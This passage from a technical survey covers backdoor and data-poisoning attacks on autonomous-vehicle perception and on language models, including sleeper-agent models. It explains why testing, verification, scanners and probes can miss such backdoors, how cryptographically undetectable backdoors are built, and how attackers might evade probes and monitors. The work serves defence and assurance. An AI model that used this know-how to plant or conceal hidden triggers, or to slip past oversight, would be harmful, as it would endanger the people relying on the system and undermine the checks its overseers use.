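A different kind of sensor seems a more promising second channel, since a printed sticker has little effect on the distances that a lidar measures with laser pulses. However, many systems feed camera and lidar data into a single network trained on one set of labels.

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three such networks by altering only the camera images. Fusion gave some protection against older attacks, because these networks use only the camera pixels that line up with laser points, which removes most of an ordinary trigger. Three older attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on one network, but two of them succeeded more than 90% of the time on another. *BadFusion* placed a plain-coloured patch where laser points were densest and succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three networks.

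*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) showed that the reverse attack also works, poisoning only the lidar data and leaving the camera images clean. The trigger was a metal plate coated with titanium dioxide paint, which reflects the laser strongly from many angles. It cost under $10 and was disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign on a car's rear window. In tests with real sensor recordings, the attack's success rate was 95.91% against a camera-lidar network and between 90% and 94% against three lidar-only detectors.

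Both teams poisoned 15% of the training data, 1,500 times the share in the running example, and targeted cars rather than pedestrians. Most of the success rates are for shrinking boxes rather than removing them, although both attacks could also make cars disappear. The results still show that two sensors feeding one trained network are not two independent channels, because the network learns how to use both from the same false labels.

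*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends using sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels, along with diverse training sets and toolchains. It also advises developers to weigh the benefits of this diversity against the extra complexity and larger attack surface, since each added supplier is another company an attacker could compromise.

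### Supervisors, other sensors and fallbacks

Some safeguards work without anyone knowing why the learned component went wrong. The architectural considerations in ISO/IEC TR 5469 include mechanisms that detect a problem and switch, and supervision functions that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a monitor outside the learned component that checks the component's output, or feedback from the brakes or steering. If the monitor detects a danger, it stops the component or substitutes a safe value.

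In a design where a monitor takes on the integrity level that the learned component would have had, engineers can treat the learned component as QM. This is attractive because they can write a simple monitor as ordinary software and review every line. It also means the safety standard sets no special requirements for the training data. That is acceptable only if the monitor can catch every dangerous output, including any that an attacker designed to get past it.

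A limit works well against extreme outputs. In the earlier example of a lane-detection backdoor triggered by a traffic cone, a supervisor that caps how sharply the car can steer would block a sudden swerve into the opposite lane. But if the supervisor permits a sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second, which ordinary lane-keeping might need, a backdoor could move the car 1.5 metres in 15 seconds without breaking the rule. Similarly, a cap set at the highest warfarin dose that any patient takes would not protect a patient who needs a low dose and receives 75% more.

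Limits on the output cannot catch a missed pedestrian in the running example, because the detector's dangerous output, "no person", is also the correct output for most of every journey. A shrunken bounding box can pass a plausibility check too, if its size would be normal for a more distant object.

The supervisor therefore needs an independent source of evidence. A radar with conventionally programmed software could detect solid objects in the car's path without relying on labelled training data. Suppose it misses 1 person in 100, far more than either detector, but is unaffected by the sticker. Adding it to the two backdoored detectors brings the joint miss rate back to about 1 in 1,000,000 when the trigger appears by chance. If an attacker supplies the trigger every time, the car misses 1 person in 100 instead of everyone. Here, adding a mediocre channel with a separate origin improves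 safety more than adding a third excellent detector trained on the same images.

The attacker can weaken this protection by choosing the place as well as the moment. Radar has trouble separating a person from a large metal object close by, and in the running example the person is standing beside a parked van. The radar's average of 1 miss in 100 does not apply to a scene the attacker chose because radar performs badly there. Engineers should therefore assume the first channel has failed and test the second in its worst conditions, instead of multiplying the two channels' average miss rates.

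The supervisor must also be out of the attacker's reach. Ladkin points out that an intruder who can reprogram a protective device can stop it from performing its safety function. A supervisor that receives its software through the same update system as the detector may fail along with it.

Finally, the car needs a safe response when the channels disagree. It can slow down, stop or hand control to the driver, but none of these is safe everywhere. Stopping on a motorway, for example, creates a new hazard. If the supervisor reacts to every disagreement, an attacker can use the same sticker to halt traffic. Designers can make it more tolerant to avoid needless stops, but then a backdoor can cause larger disagreements without triggering a response.

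## Why testing and verification cannot rule out a dormant backdoor

Suppose the carmaker tests the detector on 100,000 frames of people in the road, drawn at random from recordings of ordinary driving, and it finds the person every time. No real detector would do this well, but a perfect result shows the most that random testing can establish.

### What 100,000 frames without a failure show

Let $p$ be the probability that the detector fails on one frame. If the frames are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ frames is $1-(1-p)^n$. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula. A run of $N$ frames without a failure has probability $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

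$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 100,000 frames, the bound is 3 failures in 100,000. It holds for frames drawn from the operational distribution, which describes the inputs a system receives in normal use and how often each occurs. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand has the same basis, since it weights each wrong answer by how often the input occurs.

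Suppose the sticker appears beside a person in 1 frame in a billion. The chance that any of the 100,000 test frames includes it is about 1 in 10,000, so the backdoored detector will almost certainly pass. The bound is correct for normal use, where the backdoor adds almost nothing to the failure rate. But after release the attacker can put the sticker wherever people cross the road. The bound does not apply to the resulting frames, because they do not come from the distribution that the carmaker sampled.

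| How often the trigger appears in ordinary driving | Chance that 100,000 frames include it | Frames needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame in 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 1 frame in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 frame in 1,000,000,000 | 0.01% | 3 billion |
| Never, until the attacker uses it | 0% | No number is enough |

At ten frames per second, three billion frames amount to about 83,000 hours, which a few hundred cars could record in a few months. However, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent tests. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes much longer than running the system. An attacker can keep the sticker out of every recording by giving it a design that does not yet exist anywhere.

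Even if the test frames included the sticker, a detector with a 3% miss rate would produce about 3,000 misses, so a single miss beside the sticker would be easy to overlook.

### Older results on very high reliability

Engineers established the limits of testing long before data poisoning became a concern. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed, so testers could expect to wait more than a million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

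Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing time enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from an experimental program and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be after a period without failures. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge who has watched the system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

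$$P(T > t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An observer needs to have seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of seeing a billion more.

Prior confidence in a detector would reduce the amount of testing needed, and a supplier might offer its record on earlier projects as grounds for that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record helps only a little. After $n$ successes in $n$ projects, with no other prior knowledge, the expected probability that the next project succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For a supplier that has delivered ten good detectors in a row, this is 11/12. The calculation also assumes that the projects are independent and equally likely to succeed, but an attacker may target the eleventh detector because it will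 go into cars.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, but Part 7 recognises that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

The older results are mainly about not having enough time to test, but a backdoor adds a problem that more time does not solve. Butler and Finelli explain that software seems to fail at random only because its surroundings supply inputs at random. Their formula assumes that $p$ stays constant, and they warn that the analysis becomes even harder if it does not. Littlewood and Strigini likewise require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use, and they say that test results from one environment cannot be used to predict a program's reliability in another. An attacker who puts up stickers after the test changes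 the environment.

An accidental fault that testers miss because it rarely causes errors will usually do little harm, for the same reason. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A backdoor's trigger, however, can be equally rare during testing and then appear every day in operation.

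### Other kinds of test evidence

Besides random sampling, engineers building a safety case for the detector would test each written requirement, measure how thoroughly the tests exercised the software, disturb the inputs, simulate difficult scenes and drive prototypes on real roads.

Requirements-based tests check whether a system meets written requirements, such as "detect a person 80 metres away at night in rain". Engineers can't write a requirement about a specific sticker they don't know about, and ISO/IEC list the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI systems. An engineer could add a general requirement that the system must detect a person regardless of what object is beside them, and test it with a thousand everyday objects. This would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a traffic cone, and might expose one with a broader trigger than the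 attacker intended. A particular printed design is much harder to find by trial and error, since even a patch of 3 by 3 grey pixels has $256^9$ possible patterns, or about 5 billion trillion.

Coverage measures work well against a backdoor in ordinary code. If a programmer wrote "if the sticker is present, report no person", the tests would never execute that branch. A branch coverage report would list it as untested, and a reviewer would ask what it was for. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that, depending on the integrity level, standards require tests to execute every statement, execute every branch, or meet a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage. Under that criterion, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

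The backdoor is in the neural network's weights, not in a separate branch of its code. Every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single image can execute nearly all the code without triggering the backdoor. Researchers have therefore proposed neuron coverage, which measures how many neurons became active at least once during testing. A neuron that responded only to the sticker would remain inactive in tests without the sticker, and testers might notice it. But the network can also recognise the sticker through an unusual combination of neurons, each of which other images have already activated. A thousand neurons that can each be on or off have $2^{1000}$ combinations, and no test suite can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Bensalem and colleagues add that neurons, unlike program variables, lack clear meanings, so coverage may be unrelated to the property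 the tester cares about.

Robustness tests apply noise, blur, brightness changes or known attacks to the test images. A detector can withstand all of these and still respond to a trigger sticker, because none of them adds that sticker to an image. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) notes that testing against specific attacks provides little evidence of robustness to stronger, untested ones. A test that searches for the most damaging patch has a better chance of finding the trigger, and backdoor scanners build on this idea.

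Simulation can produce millions of rare scenes, such as a child running out between parked cars in fog, but it can only combine the objects in its library. If the library contains traffic cones, the simulator will sooner or later place one beside a lane and reveal the cone-triggered backdoor described earlier. No amount of simulated driving will produce the sticker if it is missing from the library. Even a sticker in the library might not activate the backdoor if the simulator draws it differently from how it appears in a camera image.

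Field trials can expose a car to situations missing from a test library. Suppose 100 prototypes each drive for 1,000 hours, and a car encounters the sticker beside a person in its path by chance once every 100,000 hours on average. The trial then has about a 63% chance of at least one such encounter. If one occurred, the safety driver would brake and the engineers would have a recording of a missed pedestrian, but they might blame shadow or the person's clothing rather than the sticker. An attacker can avoid even this risk of discovery by keeping the sticker off the streets until the trial is over.

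### What a proof about a network establishes

Formal verification can cover more than testing because a proof holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody tested. For neural networks, engineers usually verify local robustness. They take one image $x_0$ and prove that small changes to it never alter the output.

In a simple version of the method, the verifier gives each pixel a range, for example its original brightness plus or minus 8 levels out of 255. It uses these ranges to calculate the range of values each neuron in the first layer can take, then repeats the calculation for each later layer. If the lowest possible score for "person" is still above the highest possible score for "no person", the proof is complete. The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, so the verifier may fail to prove something true, but any proof it completes is valid.

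A black sticker on a white van changes some pixels by more than 200 levels, far outside the range the proof covers. The proof therefore holds whether or not the detector has a backdoor. It also covers only one photograph and its near copies, so a photograph of a different street needs its own proof.

Widening the range to include every possible sticker does not work either. If every pixel may change by 200 levels, the range includes images from which the person has disappeared, and a good detector should report nobody in them. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes the same difficulty with handwritten digits, where adding a line to the top of a "1" should change the answer. According to the paper, certified robustness rules out backdoors triggered by small changes to the image, but not those with physical triggers or triggers that depend on what the scene contains.

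### Proving that no trigger exists

A more suitable property allows large changes, but only within a small patch. In the notation used earlier, $f$ is the network, $\tau(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger added, and $j$ is the output that the attacker wants. The two questions are then:

$$\text{Local robustness:}\quad \forall x \text{ near } x_0:\ f(x) = f(x_0)$$

$$\text{Backdoor:}\quad \exists \tau\ \forall x:\ f(\tau(x)) = j$$

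The second question is whether a single trigger works on every image. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* that separate proofs for each image do not answer this well. If one patch fools the network on one image and a different patch fools it on another, checking the images separately would count both as failures, even if no single patch worked on both. Their method requires the change to be the same across a batch of images, and they used it to identify the output classes that backdoors targeted.

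Searching over triggers also makes the problem harder. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether a trigger exists, for a fixed patch and a finite set of pixel values, is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of computational problems by difficulty. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can settle every case just by calling a robustness verifier a manageable number of times; it must also search the possible triggers in some other way. The result concerns the hardest cases, so particular networks may be easier to check, and it is separate from the cryptographic theorems about undetectable backdoors.

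Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, carried out such proofs on real but small networks that classify handwritten digits. They looked for triggers of 3 by 3 pixels. For each possible position of the patch, their software lets the nine pixels take any value and works out the conditions the patch must meet to fool the network on each image in a set. If no patch at any position meets the conditions for all the images, no single trigger of that size works on the whole set.

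Most of their 51 networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had layers of 1,024. They used up to 100 images for each check and completed the proof for 455 of 510 combinations of network and target digit, including all those for the largest networks. One of these took nearly four hours. But the proof excludes only a trigger that works on every image in the set, so a trigger that works on 99 out of 100 could still exist.

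To rule out less reliable triggers, Pham and Sun drew many random sets of five images and combined the proofs with statistics. A trigger with a 90% success rate fools the network on all five images in a set at least $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. If such a trigger exists, the software can therefore clear at most 41% of the sets. If it clears significantly more, the trigger almost certainly does not exist.

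They tried this on six networks, none with more than 50 neurons per layer. With a 90% success rate and five images per set, they ruled out a backdoor for all ten digits in three networks and for nine digits in a fourth. When they lowered the success rate to 80%, more runs reached the time limit of up to ten hours. Backdoors with lower success rates would be even harder to rule out, but one that makes a car miss half of the people beside a sticker is still dangerous.

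Pham and Sun poisoned 20% of the training data for 45 networks, and the attack worked well enough to test in 33. In all 33, the software recovered the exact white square they had planted. It also found two working triggers in a network that nobody had poisoned.

This improves considerably on the earlier work that Pham and Sun describe, which could certify only against two-pixel triggers on a two-layer network with two possible answers. But the method is still far from being able to verify a pedestrian detector. Pham and Sun's images have 784 grey pixels, and the trigger is in the same place in every image, whereas a sticker on a van grows, tilts and changes brightness as the car approaches. The computing time also rises with the cube of the number of neurons in the widest layer, so a layer ten times as wide can take a thousand times as long. Larger images add further time because they have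 more possible trigger positions.

Even a successful proof applies only to a mathematical description of the network. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software proofs in general, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its numerical precision, rather than by the image. A proof about the supplier's original network may not hold for the compressed copy on the car's chip.

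Another approach is to prove that altered training data cannot change a network's answer. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) calculates limits on all the weights that training could produce if an attacker altered the data within stated bounds. If every network within those limits gives the right answer for an input, no alteration within the bounds can change that answer. The method works without guessing the trigger, but the engineer still has to guess how much the attacker could alter. A guarantee for ordinary photographs also does not cover a photograph with the sticker in it.

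### The comparison with ordinary bugs

A software engineer might object that testing has never proved the absence of ordinary bugs either, yet people still fly in aircraft full of software. That objection is partly fair. In slides from 2025, Strigini says that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong", and that human wickedness is not the reason. It would be unreasonable to demand more certainty about backdoors than anyone has about the rest of the car.

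Unlike an accidental bug, a backdoor can be designed to evade the test plan, because the attacker can choose a trigger that none of the likely test scenes contains. Adding a published list of test objects would help catch accidental bugs, but an attacker might use the list to choose an object that is not on it.

For accidental bugs, a clean test result supports the claim that failures will be rare on the road, as long as the road resembles the test. With a backdoor, the attacker intends to violate that condition. The carmaker can still put the figure of 3 in 100,000 in its safety case if it states the condition too. Evidence that nobody can violate the condition has to come from elsewhere, starting with who was able to change the images and the pretrained model.

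## What inspecting a model for backdoors can and cannot show

The carmaker can examine the detector itself instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up in a test. If 100 altered images changed what the network does, they must have changed some of its weights. An inspector who does not know the trigger can search for an input that acts like one, compare the weights with those of other networks, or read the network's internal activations while it runs.

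### Working backwards to a trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for a trigger by optimisation, much as training looks for good weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, count it among the seminal defences. The inspector picks a possible target class $j$ and searches for one patch that makes the network answer $j$ on every clean image $x_i$. If $m$ marks the pixels that the patch covers and $\delta$ holds their colours, the search in simplified form is

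$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,\delta),\, j\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the network classifies the patched images as $j$, and the second penalises large patches. The inspector repeats the search for every class. Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed limit should take a large patch, because the patch has to hide most of the real sign. In a network with the sticky-note backdoor described earlier, a small patch is enough. A class that needs an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious. For the pedestrian detector, the inspector would search for a patch that removes the boxes around people.

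The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks about the same each time. According to Reese and colleagues, it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger resembles ordinary image content. The search can also stop at a poor solution, so unlike the exhaustive proofs for small networks in the previous section, a failed search does not prove that no patch exists.

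A recovered patch may also be hard to recognise. Reese and colleagues describe a tool entered in a 2024 competition, in which 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from eight options. From this tool's output, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple. An engineer who cannot tell what the patch depicts will have trouble finding the object in old recordings or on the street.

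### Comparing weights and reading activations

To analyse weights, an inspector collects many clean and deliberately backdoored networks and trains a second model to distinguish them using statistics of their weights. Reordering the neurons within a layer does not change what the network computes, so some methods sort the weights first. The analysis is fast because it does not run the network on any images. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small networks and that the statistical traces of a backdoor fade in large ones. A carmaker with a single detector is also unlikely to have many similar networks for comparison.

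Activations are the values that neurons compute for an input. A linear probe is a simple way to read them. The inspector averages the activations for inputs that trigger the backdoor, subtracts the average for other inputs, and measures how far a new input's activations lie in the resulting direction. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

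Across 40 language models, Reese and colleagues' best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.935, but they needed the trigger to build it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that scored above 0.99 on "sleeper agent" models without examples of the trigger. It also warns that an attacker who knows about the probe could train a backdoor to evade it. Since a probe responds only when the trigger is in the input, it is more useful as a monitor in the car than as a check before release.

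Finding where a network detects a trigger does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German on a trigger. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the switch. Qin, Hua and colleagues used internal features to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

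### The TrojAI results

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The US standards institute NIST ran competing teams' detectors on clean and backdoored networks that the teams had not seen. The programme called backdoors "Trojans".

Reese and colleagues concluded in the final report that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach. Its best AUC was 0.91 on image classifiers in the first round, and 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors, the kind of network in the running example. It reached 1.00 on language models but only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic.

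Even when a scanner has a high AUC, the inspector must choose a threshold, and false alarms can far outnumber real findings when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If it scans 1,000 models and one has a backdoor, it will flag about 100 clean models and probably the backdoored one.

The scores also depended on which models were tested. Several detectors that did well on one round of image classifiers did poorly on the rounds before and after it. Many detectors were sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and a supplier may use different settings from the people who built the test.

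Unreliable backdoors could be harder to find. Reese and colleagues tested four scanners that had perfect scores on language models on 12 models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, the median drop in AUC from weaker backdoors was less than 0.05.

Scanners also flagged networks that nobody had poisoned. Reese and colleagues attribute these alarms to "natural trojans", their term for accidental shortcuts like the one involving road-works barriers. A security team looking for an attacker would treat such an alarm as false, but it may be a real finding for a safety team.

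Despite the perfect score on language models, the final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest ones. These findings are compatible because the language models in that round had fixed trigger phrases, and the programme did not evaluate frontier models, such as those with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

An inspector cannot try every phrase on a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples:

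1. They give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 ways, using different settings for how it chooses words. Backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
2. They group similar outputs and keep fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, on the assumption that the trigger will recur.
3. They put each fragment before a few ordinary questions and measure three effects. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. They keep the ten fragments with the strongest combined signal.
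4. They compare longer answers with and without each fragment. If any fragment changes the behaviour by more than a set threshold, they classify the model as backdoored.

The scanner's test set contained 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code. None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

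A scanner's results depend heavily on the models it is tested on. BAIT, an older scanner, had a perfect AUC in TrojAI, but in Microsoft's tests on three families of models it caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models. A newer scanner, built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, caught between 67% and 100%. They also poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, so the ranking might differ in an independent test.

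Their scanner benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that alternative trigger words could activate one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues focus on fixed triggers and acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner, which would include the supplier's watermark discussed earlier. Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, so the carmaker cannot assume it would work on a pedestrian detector.

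The scanner may also find little to extract when the trigger is broader. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested the idea behind the scanner's first step rather than the complete scanner.

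*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a way to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. The method showed promise against five kinds of attack, but it requires the inspector to train the model further.

### A backdoor that no efficient inspection can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner, existing or future. In the paper, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier $\tilde h$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any input $x$ into an input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer, $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$.

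"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspection procedure $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

No procedure with a realistic amount of computing time can identify the backdoored classifier noticeably more reliably than guessing. This result depends on how much the inspector can see.

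| | Inspector sees only outputs | Inspector also sees weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Cryptographic assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (for the cosine network) |
| After seeing one triggered input | Others still cannot make new ones | Anyone can reuse the trigger |

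For the outputs-only result, the attacker adds a routine that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it finds one. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, so no efficient search will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the checking routine but still could not find an input that triggers it.

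The stronger result hides the backdoor from someone who has every weight. It applies to networks that compute

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Honest training draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and then learns the $w_i$. The attacker instead draws vectors that look random but whose product with a secret key $k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

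$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. An inspector would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem to spot the pattern in the $g_i$. That problem is at least as hard as lattice problems that underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with the more common ReLU neurons, based on a different hardness assumption.

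### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that some backdoors can be hidden, but not that attackers hide real ones this way. Most of the backdoors in the TrojAI and Microsoft tests were detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call their full-weights result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. A modern pedestrian detector has many layers, and developers train all or most of them.

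The attacker also needs control over training or the finished model. The publisher of a pretrained model has that control, unlike a labeller who alters 100 images. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their strict test, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces.

Delivering the trigger is also difficult on the road, because a digital signature has to reach the network almost unchanged and a camera adds blur, noise and changes of light. The 2022 paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the signature more tolerant of such changes, but it does not test a physical trigger.

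An attacker may not need cryptography to hide a backdoor, because current scanners could miss a trigger that is too broad, too unreliable or too unusual for them. No known theorem establishes how often this happens.

### When detection at run time is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than inspecting a model with no particular input in mind. The defender sees one input and has to decide whether it is the trigger.

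"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker builds a function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must determine which pair it was given.

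With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly $1 - d\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect model's answers, then has the learned functions vote on the input in question. If $f^*$ is wrong only very rarely, most samples contain no wrong answers, and the vote reveals whether the model's answer on that input is wrong. But for this to work on a class with a VC dimension of 10 million, $\varepsilon$ would have to be far below 1 in 10 million.

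When the defender has limited computing time, whether a defence exists depends on the kind of model. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, that class also has an efficient defence. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can just check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because an exception that affects few inputs needs a long branch. For general circuits of polynomial size, Christiano and colleagues prove that there is no efficient defence if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a method of scrambling programs) exist.

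Their positive results hold only if the attack works for a randomly chosen trigger. Without that condition, the attacker could pick a trigger for which detection is impossible. In the running example, the attacker chose the sticker, so the carmaker cannot rely on these guarantees.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A supplier might skip detection and clean every downloaded model. The obvious way to do this is to retrain on clean data, but some backdoors have survived later safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary gradient training leaves it unchanged. A supplier would probably notice that training had no effect, but a less extreme version might go unnoticed.

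Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor, often because they are mostly inactive on clean images. Another method, selective amnesia, trains the network on random labels until it loses both its ability to do its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean set.

TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success they removed by the share of accuracy they preserved, so a perfect repair scored 1. Reese and colleagues report that simple weight pruning scored 0.52 on image classifiers. After pruning, the triggers still worked 24% of the time, and models that had never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate. A system that corrected the network's activations while the network ran scored above 0.9. Its developers had trained it on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors triggered by patches, so its training had already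 included that kind of attack.

Results for language models have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points to targeted latent adversarial training, which removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues nevertheless conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. Repairing a detector also changes its weights, so the carmaker would have to repeat its safety tests.

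*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives guarantees, for some simple problems, that a backdoor can be removed without being detected. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels. The majority answer over many choices of $u$ is almost certainly right, even if the program gives the wrong answer for $x+y$ directly.

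The same idea works on a model whose correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. To answer a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$, extrapolates to $x^*$, and takes the median over several repetitions. Corrupting the answers around $x^*$ does not help the attacker, because the queries are usually far from it. Goldwasser and colleagues have a related method for polynomials, and another that produces an entire clean model for problems such as shallow decision trees.

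These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, but they depend on the true answers having a simple mathematical form, such as a linear function of the inputs. Whether a million pixels show a person is far from a linear function of the pixels. In the basic linear method, errors also grow in proportion to the number of input values. The theory therefore shows that it can be possible to remove a backdoor even when detecting it is impossible, but it does not yet give the carmaker's supplier a usable method.

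### A clean scan in a safety argument

How much should a clean result reassure the carmaker? Let $\pi$ be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, $r$ the share of backdoors that the scanner catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate. After a clean scan,

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

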